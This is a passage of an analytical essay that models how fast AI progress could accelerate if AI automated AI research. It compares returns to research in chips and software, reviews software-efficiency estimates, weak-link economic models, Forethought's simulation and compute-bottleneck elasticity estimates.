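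Research effort then grew at

(0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) = 1.15

and so

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

The estimate of 0.96 is just below 1, but the difference is far too small to matter given the quality of the data. The comparison with the chip figure of about 5 is more informative, because that figure also measures the return to all research spending and is about five times as large.

As with chips, the return to labour alone is r multiplied by labour's share, which gives 0.96 × 0.33, or about 0.3. It is 0.4 if computing power's share is 59 percent, the lower figure, and 0.2 if that share is 75 percent. The equivalent figure for chips was about 3. The same adjustment would reduce Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

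*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches almost the same r with slightly different figures. It assumes that software efficiency, staff and computing power all triple each year, which makes r exactly 1 however the budget is divided between staff and computing power. But both calculations use the same estimate of software progress, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

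These calculations have the same weakness as Intel's figures in the chip record, because OpenAI was growing much faster than AI research as a whole and used ideas from people it did not employ. If worldwide research effort grew at half OpenAI's rate, r would be about 1.9 and the return to labour alone about 0.6. Whether the division of the budget matters is less certain, because that depends on how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to measure at four AI developers.

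The ratio is also going out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. When part of the research effort grows that fast, progress and effort no longer grow steadily together, so dividing one growth rate by the other can mislead as badly as it did for Stockfish.

### Newer measurements of software progress

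Both company-based calculations use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) lists central estimates from 2025 of three-fold to 20-fold a year. Ho's own best guess is ten-fold, including post-training, with an 80 percent range of two-fold to 50-fold.

The range is so wide partly because companies have stopped publishing how much computing power they use. One method is to pick a level of ability and look for models that reached it with less and less computing power. The resulting estimate can be far off when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the computing power. Taken literally, that is a five-fold gain per month, or more than 200-million-fold per year.

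Another method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho's version assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that without this assumption, estimated yearly growth could be as much as nine times slower. Tests also overstate progress when developers train models specifically to do well on them.

Going from three-fold to ten-fold progress a year should only about double estimates of r, not increase them "several-fold" as Ho says. This is because r depends on the number of doublings, and tripling is 1.6 doublings while a ten-fold gain is 3.3. The table shows what different rates of progress would imply if all research inputs together tripled each year and labour made up a third of the cost.

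| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r, counting all research inputs | Return to labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 27-fold | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Efficiency would have to grow 27-fold a year for labour alone to pass the dividing line. That rate is within Ho's range but well above his best guess. Even at that rate, r for all inputs would be lower than the chip figure.

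### Gains that appear only at large scale

The first two rows of the table come from research that casts doubt on what all these measurements mean. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency that an earlier study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the change in the model's basic design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so some of the improvements had overlapping effects. After adding inventions they had not tested, such as better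 selection of training data, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from a single change. The leading language models used a design called the LSTM until 2017, when developers replaced it with the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The Transformer's advantage kept growing with the size of the training run.

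If extended to the largest training runs of 2023, these trends could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352. Dividing computing power better between larger models and more data, which also matters more in large training runs, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain, measured in doublings.

This affects r because earlier estimates assumed that efficiency rose when researchers discovered something new. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew every time developers built a larger model, even if nobody had a new idea. If a measurement counts that growth as research progress, it overstates what the researchers did and makes r too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

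C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's ability, A is the quality of its algorithms, T is the computing power used to train it, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms don't raise C until T also increases. If real software worked like this, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress.

Real software is probably not that extreme. Someone with 2023's computers in 2012 could have gained several hundred-fold by inventing the Transformer, without buying more chips. Large gains are possible with fixed computing power if another invention of that kind remains to be found. But progress would then depend on a few rare discoveries, and the smooth curves behind most estimates of r are little help in predicting how often researchers would make them.

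The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. Reaching the scale of 2023 training runs meant extrapolating the trends over at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing power, and the Transformer's advantage might not have kept growing at the same rate. The experiments also leave out post-training.

Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest. Developers used to train models on unfiltered web pages, but now use carefully selected text, material written by other models, and exercises with answers that a computer can check. He points out that models improved during the previous year although training runs had not grown much, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does. AI systems could do a lot of this work, so progress from data might slow less than progress from scale if the stock of chips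 stayed fixed.

However, some of these gains come from distillation and are less impressive than they look. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the computing power. But estimates of software progress usually leave out the computing power used to train the larger model. Distillation makes AI cheaper to run, which would increase the number of automated researchers, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the original.

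After weighing the faster estimates of progress against the importance of scale, Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. That seems reasonable, because the faster estimates roughly double r, but excluding progress that depended on larger training runs could reduce it by as much or more. For example, if efficiency at a fixed scale improved only 1.5-fold a year, the central estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to about 0.7.

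### Experiments that could narrow the range

More years of the same data would help less than they did for chips, because researchers, computing power and the size of training runs have all grown together. Separating their effects requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small models keep working in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from data. Only a few companies could afford to run such tests at the scale of the most advanced models.

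*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies could start more cheaply by asking their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems. The managers' answers would be opinions, but current estimates depend on guesses about a single company's budget.

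## How much faster would progress be if AI did the research?

The extra labour from automating AI research would first make progress jump to a faster pace, and better AI would then supply still more labour. The size of the jump depends on λ, which cannot be estimated from the chip data, so those data are a better guide to what happens after the jump.

### The initial jump

In the idea production function, multiplying research labour by N multiplies the pace of progress by N^λ. Ten times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast if λ is 1, 5.6 times as fast if λ is 0.75, and about three times as fast if λ is 0.5.

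If labour then stays constant, the gain fades, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. With the β of 0.2 from the chip data, the growth rate halves each time the technology improves 32-fold. Suppose the chip industry was doubling transistor density every two years, then suddenly had ten times as many researchers and never hired any more. If λ is 1, its pace would return to the old level after a 100,000-fold improvement, which would take 13 years instead of the 33 needed at the old pace. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, which give the same r, the speedup would be smaller but fade more slowly. It would still last until a 100,000-fold improvement, but reaching that would take about 20 years.

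In general, when research labour jumps N-fold, the technology improves N^r-fold before the effect wears off. The effect therefore lasts very long when r is 5. With ten times the labour, it wears off after only a 25-fold improvement if r is 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, and after a five-fold improvement if r is 0.7.

AI labour would probably not stay constant, though. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while that of AI grows about 25-fold. Each year, AI of a given ability became about ten times cheaper to run, and developers had about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. If both trends continued after AI contributed as much as all human researchers, total research effort a year later would be 26 times the human contribution. Progress would then be 26 times as fast as with people alone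 if λ is 1, or five times as fast if λ is 0.5. On these figures, the increase would take months, and some of it would come from new chips.

### When better AI adds to the labour

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that self-improving AI could also bring important growth that falls short of an explosion.

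If research labour doubles whenever the technology does, each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β). So

length of the next doubling = length of the last one × 2^(β−λ)

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so regularly that an infinite number of them fits into a finite time:

time until the technology becomes infinite = 1 ÷ ((λ − β) × initial growth rate)

For chips, the initial growth rate is 35 percent a year, or a doubling every two years. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the first doubling after automation takes about 18 months instead of 24, because labour grows during that time. Each later doubling takes 57 percent as long as the one before, and in the model the technology level becomes infinite 3.6 years after automation. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, r is the same, but reaching infinity takes about seven years.

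The software cases in the table start from a doubling every eight months, Epoch AI's estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023. A faster starting pace would shorten all the times in proportion. The r of 1.4 is again the computer vision estimate, and 0.7 is half that, to allow for fixed computing power. Both cases assume a λ of 0.7.

| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time until infinite |
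|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 57% | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Chips | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 76% | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Software | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 87% | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Software | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 123% | 22 years | Never |

At the old pace, a 1,000-fold improvement would take 20 years in chips and a little under seven in software. Progress in the last row is slower than that, even though AI does the research, because the old pace depended on a workforce that grew quickly every year, while in this calculation labour grows only as fast as the software improves.

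The table also leaves out the initial jump in speed, which makes a large difference. Suppose automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast, which takes about 20 times the labour when λ is 0.7. With an r of 1.4, software then improves 1,000-fold in five to six months. With an r of 0.7, it takes 2.8 years, which is still four years sooner than without automation, and by the end progress has slowed to its old pace.

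### Where the equations stop working

No technology becomes infinite, so when the equation predicts that one will, it is being used outside the conditions in which it applies. In the faster chip case, this happens early. The fifth doubling would take less than nine weeks, so if a round of trial wafers takes ten weeks, engineers would have to complete the doubling before they had tested a single batch. The eleventh doubling would take about two days. The chip data come from 43 years in which every doubling took about two years, so they provide no evidence about doublings that take days.

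Software has fewer physical steps, but it reaches the same problem sooner if there is a large jump. With an r of 1.4 and an eight-fold jump, even the first doubling takes less than a month, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can make some improvements without retraining a model, so a doubling in a month is possible, but a long series of ever-shorter doublings is much harder to believe.

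The equation assumes that every improvement adds to research labour immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between research and deployment, along with the growing difficulty of research. In its model, improvement starts to amplify itself when the whole research system crosses a stability boundary, rather than when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. With even a short fixed delay, growth in the simple equation no longer becomes infinite, because the latest improvements cannot add to labour until the delay has passed, and a finite amount of labour can make only finite progress in that time. Growth could still be extremely fast, but its speed would depend on the delay, just as the speed of the reaction in Fermi's reactor depended on its delayed neutrons.

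The technology itself also has limits. Forethought represents them by subtracting the same amount from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. A high starting r then helps in a second way, because r stays above 1 for longer. If r started at 5, it would fall below 1 only after four fifths of the doublings between today's technology and its limit, compared with one sixth if it started at 1.2. Other patterns are possible, and returns could stay high until the limit was close or collapse long before it.

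### When people still do some of the work

Each of these cases assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, their share limits the gain, however fast and cheap the AI is.

Suppose a research project consists of many tasks and AI does some of them instantly, so that the researchers can move to the tasks that remain. If the project needs all of its tasks in fixed proportions and people still do 20 percent of them, research effort can rise at most five-fold. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the limit is higher:

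largest possible gain = (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is 0 for fixed proportions, and the formula holds for values below 1.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first half of the tasks multiplies research effort by no more than four in any column, whereas going from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the limit by at least five. The pace of progress rises by less than research effort if λ is below 1. These figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that researchers whose tasks are automated can do any of the remaining tasks equally well.

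*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its model on tasks because the usual equation has an absurd consequence. If only the total amount of labour matters, enough first-year computer science students must be better at AI research than Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models. In the task model, cheaper AI supplies more labour for the tasks that AI can already do, which brings research closer to the limits in the table. More capable AI can do more of the tasks, which raises those limits. A developer who has already reached the limit would therefore gain almost nothing by halving the cost of running its AI systems.

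### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". People now have 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they had access to in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks AI may well accelerate economic growth, but only after it has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that he reaches this view while accepting that AI itself will keep improving very rapidly.

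*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models this in more detail, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If everything software does now became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, national income would rise by only about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. If the same happened to all the work people could do remotely at a computer, about a third of the economy, income would rise by 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3.

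They then let automation spread over time and speed up research. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American business generally, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

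The feedback in the computer-industry case is strong even though the return to research is low. Jones and Tonetti use an r of one third, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy. But a 1% improvement in ideas raises output, and therefore research spending, by much more than 1%, so the combined feedback is about 2, well above the dividing line of 1. Their short formula for the time until growth becomes infinite, which has the same form as the one for chips, gives 23 years from a start in 2020. In the full simulation, it takes about 40 years, and they attribute the slowness to weak links.

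The least reliable part of this analysis is the estimate of how quickly tasks were automated in the past. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 150 tasks for each industry and judge when machines took them over, and they call the measurement "heroic". They estimate that in American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. The results also changed between drafts. The January 2026 draft included only the slow case, with output 4 percent above its trend by 2040. Jones and Tonetti added the computer-industry case in March.

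Coey (2026) responds to the January figure in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He objects that the model has one stock of ideas, which improves every task, while real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also doesn't treat ideas about AI separately, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI. He suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment, because slow-growing human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. He admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

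Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but expects automation to go much faster. Jones's examples of tasks that will need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such tasks that economic growth requires, mainly because of general-purpose robots, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour.

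That last step goes too far. A slow experiment or a shortage of electricity limits output just as a shortage of people does, and the elasticity measures how much. But investment can usually relieve a shortage of equipment faster than a shortage of people. Still, the blogger is right that the two sides disagree mostly about the speed of automation, and no one can settle that with data that end in 2023.

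The economy's weak links matter less for AI research than they first appear to. Almost all the tasks in software research happen at a computer, so AI could plausibly take over the last of them long before it can do jobs like rewiring buildings or running kindergartens. AI could then improve very quickly while the economy grew slowly. The *Takeoff speeds report* allows for this possibility by measuring the growth of AI's abilities separately from the growth of its effects. The weak links most likely to remain in software research are the experiments themselves and, if AI is slow to acquire it, judgement about which experiments are worth running.

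### Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion

Forethought combined the jump, the feedback and the limits in a simulation published in August 2025. It begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After that, the company gets no new chips and never pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

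In the simplest of Forethought's calculations, the company's 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress 15 times as fast. The calculation assumes that labour supplies half of the research input and that λ is 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking speeds up progress more than extra researchers do because a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate a colleague's work.

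Forethought compared this with other estimates. Five AI researchers, asked directly, estimated an average speed-up of five-fold for AI progress as a whole, which would mean ten-fold for software if software accounts for half of all progress. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up for software. For the forecasting scenario AI 2027, researchers said they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a speed-up of about 21-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of eight-fold because weaker AI systems will have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

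| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r for labour alone, with fixed computing power | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (λ × labour's share) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before the limit, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought estimates r by adjusting the 1.4 for computer vision, much as Eth and Davidson did. It doubles the figure to account for gains in capability and raises it to 4 for post-training. It then cuts the figure to 1.7 because the stock of chips is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns are likely to worsen before full automation. The result is close to the original 1.4 only because several large corrections happen to cancel. The doubling for capability, for example, is a compromise between a factor of 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and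 one of 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using the factor of 1.7 would make the median r almost exactly 1.

The distance to the limit is even more of a guess. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 computing operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Software could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a human brain. Forethought then multiplies this by another 10^4 to 10^10, because an AI system could study far more than a person has time for, learn from better teaching material, and avoid some of the brain's physical constraints. But in the largest measured gain it cites, training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, became 100 times as efficient over three years.

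In the simulations, the chance that software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress within one year is about 60 percent, and the chance of at least ten years of progress is about 20 percent. Within four months, the chances are about 40 percent for three years of progress and about 10 percent for ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, counting both software and computing power. Three years is about how long it took to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT.

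These results depend much more on the jump than on r. Software has supplied about half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress in one year from software alone would require software to progress six times as fast as it has recently. Forethought treats each doubling of the jump between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a 60 percent chance that the jump is at least six-fold and a 17 percent chance that it is at least 20-fold, enough for ten years of progress in one. These probabilities are nearly the same as the simulation's results because progress speeds up after the jump in some simulations and slows down in others, and the two effects roughly cancel over a single year.

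The feedback is weak at the median values. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, and the pace rises at most about a third above the initial jump before the approaching limit slows it. A dramatic acceleration needs a higher r. With an r of 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after every five or six doublings of software.

So the best-known estimate of a software intelligence explosion rests largely on how much faster a few researchers think they would work with unlimited help. We cannot check that guess against the chip record. Forethought itself has little confidence in the exact numbers and calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

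It also models two variations. In one, developers use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs, so that training does not hold up research as it speeds up. This hardly changed the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before automating it completely, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 percent. That version starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, so it uses a higher r and leaves more room for improvement.

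The model also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1, and changing this assumption could affect the results far more. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found that the two were strong substitutes in one version of its analysis and almost impossible to substitute for each other in another. If the second version is right, even 900 times as much labour would do little to speed up progress.

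### Research in several fields at once

Assuming a fixed stock of chips simplifies the calculation, but AI companies would keep buying chips, and AI systems would help improve them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* considers three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or helps produce more chips. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The order is consistent with the chip data, since r is much higher for chips than for software. But software responds fastest, because the other two loops have to wait for fabs.

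These loops also strengthen one another. Better software supplies more AI labour for chip research, and better chips run more AI labour for software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links between fields of research, together with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

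The figures for chips and software show why a little automation elsewhere could matter so much. Suppose each field's research combines AI labour with other inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, and better software and better chips both add to the AI labour. Progress then accelerates if the following sum is above 1:

(r for software × AI's share of software research) + (r for chips × AI's share of chip research)

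AI's share is its exponent in the function. If AI does all software research and r is 0.7, software falls 0.3 short of the threshold. If r is 5 for chips, AI would need a 6 percent share in chip research to make up the difference. It would need 10 percent if we instead use the return of 3 for chip researchers' labour alone.

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* had already linked software, chips and spending, and also modelled AI taking over research one task at a time. It weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counted as one that AI could do only if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The 2026 paper adds a general condition for when the combined loops are strong enough.

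Automating production may matter as much as automating research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI and found that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would bring that change sooner, but might not cause it on its own.

Weak links are the main reason to doubt the six-year figure, and the Cobb-Douglas calculation leaves them out. Under the task formula, with elasticities up to 0.5, AI that could do only 5 percent of chip research tasks would raise research effort by at most about 5 to 11 percent, however many AI systems the industry ran. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. In chips, AI would have to take over the physical work of testing materials, building equipment and running fabs, as well as engineers'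 design work at a computer.

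## Does computing power limit software research as factories limit chips?

Software researchers don't have to wait for a fab, but they do have to run experiments, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number. AI could add millions of researchers without adding any chips. How much they would speed up progress depends on how far better thinking can substitute for more experiments. The only direct attempt to measure this substitution gave two opposite answers.

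### From an idea to an improvement in use

| Step | Chips | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Work out an idea | Engineers design at computers | Researchers write code at computers |
| Test it | Trial wafers spend weeks in a fab | An experiment runs on existing chips, for anything from minutes to months |
| Make the product | Toolmakers ship new machines and a chipmaker builds or refits a fab, which takes years | The developer trains a new model, which can take three months or more, or modifies an existing one |
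| Put it to use | Only chips made afterwards benefit | The developer copies it to the chips it already has |

Software and chip research both begin at a computer, and AI could take over that step in either field. The biggest difference is how soon the results can be used. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years.

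The time it takes to build new chips slows a feedback loop that runs through chip design. The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose designers make every new chip twice as powerful, and fabs switch to making it at once without producing fewer chips. After a month, total computing power is less than 10 percent higher than it would have been, because most of the chips in use are old. After a year, it is 70 percent higher. A software improvement of the same size can have its full effect within days.

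The loop through chip design is this fast only because companies are adding chips so quickly. If the stock of chips grew by 20 percent a year, the new design would add just 17 percent to total computing power in its first year.

Feedback loops that depend on better manufacturing or more production take longer, because someone has to build the machines and fabs. The finished chips then need data centres and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and AI researchers can do little about such opposition.

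These delays offset some of the advantage that chips get from their higher r. In the two years that a new manufacturing generation used to take, an AI developer could complete eight three-month training runs one after another. If each run made software 9 percent more efficient, the total gain would match a doubling of transistor density. A software loop can therefore run faster than a chip loop even with much lower returns to research, as long as those returns persist.

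The same delays are the reason for studying software with the stock of chips held fixed. At the stock's current growth rate, this approximation is fair for a few months but poor for several years.

### How many researchers can share the same chips?

Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar.

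In a typical experiment, researchers train a model with and without some change and compare the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tests of AI research ability leave out obstacles such as the long wait to find out whether a new algorithm really improved a model.

Automation would leave far fewer experiments per researcher. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so a day's output would be enough for about 20 million days of research work. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that an expert AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

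If a company with 2,000 human researchers gained 20 million AI ones, each researcher would have about one ten-thousandth as much computing power for experiments as now. The estimate of 20 million assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running models, so it would also have to stop serving its customers. AI researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for experiments, whereas chip engineers don't use up trial wafers by thinking.

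### The constant-elasticity function

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity function. For AI research it is

S = (θ × L^ρ + (1 − θ) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

S is research effort, L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments, each measured as a multiple of its level today. θ is labour's share of research costs today. σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, whereas in the previous section it was the elasticity between tasks.

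When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function used for chips. When σ is above 1, unlimited labour produces unlimited research effort even if the company never buys another chip. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With computing power fixed at today's level, research effort then approaches a limit:

largest possible S = (1/(1 − θ))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In an example from Tom Davidson, unlimited labour makes progress at most about 30 times as fast. The formula gives this result when labour's share is one half, σ is 0.83 and λ is 1, because the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is then about 5 and 2⁵ is 32.

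Most of that gain takes an enormous amount of labour. With a thousand times as many researchers, research effort rises about 10-fold, compared with 32-fold under Cobb-Douglas. With a million times as many, it rises 24-fold. A ten-fold speed-up would still cut the time needed for a year's progress to about five weeks, but adding more researchers would soon make little difference.

Small changes in either parameter move the limit a long way:

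| Elasticity (σ) | Limit if labour's share is one half | Limit if labour's share is one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 520,000 | 2,200 |

A labour share of one third is closer to what AI developers seem to spend, and it reduces Davidson's 30-fold figure to less than eightfold. An elasticity of 0.95 hardly limits anything in practice, although it is below 1, as 0.5 is. Forecasters would therefore need to measure σ quite precisely to know whether computing power would stop a software intelligence explosion within the range that matters.

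This gain eventually wears off, as it would after any one-time jump in research effort, but software could improve a great deal first. If effort can rise at most 32-fold and r for all research inputs is 1, software can improve at most 32-fold before progress falls back to its original pace. If r is 2, it can improve about 1,000-fold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives the condition for explosive growth in each case. The last column shows the result of applying it with r = 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, and labour's share at one third.

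| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Result with r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 | 1.9, so progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share is above 1 | 0.6, so progress slows |
| Below 1 | β is negative, meaning research gets easier as software improves | Progress slows after a temporary jump |

The same estimate of r therefore supports opposite forecasts depending on the elasticity σ. An analyst could be less careful about σ for chips, because r is high enough that multiplying it by labour's share still leaves about 3, but software has no such margin.

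### One set of data, two elasticities

Economists have mostly measured this elasticity for workers and machinery in manufacturing, and have often found values below 1. It is unclear whether those values are relevant to AI research. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

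They assumed that each company buys its research at the lowest possible cost. In that case,

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of computing)

Suppose the price of computing halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2, a company will use four times as much computing per researcher and spend a larger share of its budget on computing. If σ is 0.5, the company will use only 41 percent more computing per researcher, and labour's share of the budget will rise.

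With computing measured in the ordinary way, the estimate of σ is 2.58. When the relative price of computing halved, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, labour and computing replace each other easily, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

But an experiment that was large enough to be informative in 2016 may be far too small now. Whitfill and Wu's other version therefore measures computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models:

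number of experiments = x × research computing ÷ training computing

The factor x allows for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

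The two versions disagree because they price the same purchases differently. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-size experiment became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. They were replacing labour with cheaper computing if the price per unit is the right measure, or paying more for experiments they could not do without if the price per experiment is.

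Whitfill and Wu lean towards the version with full-size experiments. They reason that if the simpler version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The argument is reasonable, but the data are too weak to settle the matter. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run hardly changes in their data.

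That assumption also explains why the full-size version appears to fit so well. It accounts for 98 percent of the variation in research computing per employee, but one of its explanatory variables is training computing, and research computing is just training computing divided by three. Once training computing is accounted for, the differences left to explain are mostly in how many people each company employed.

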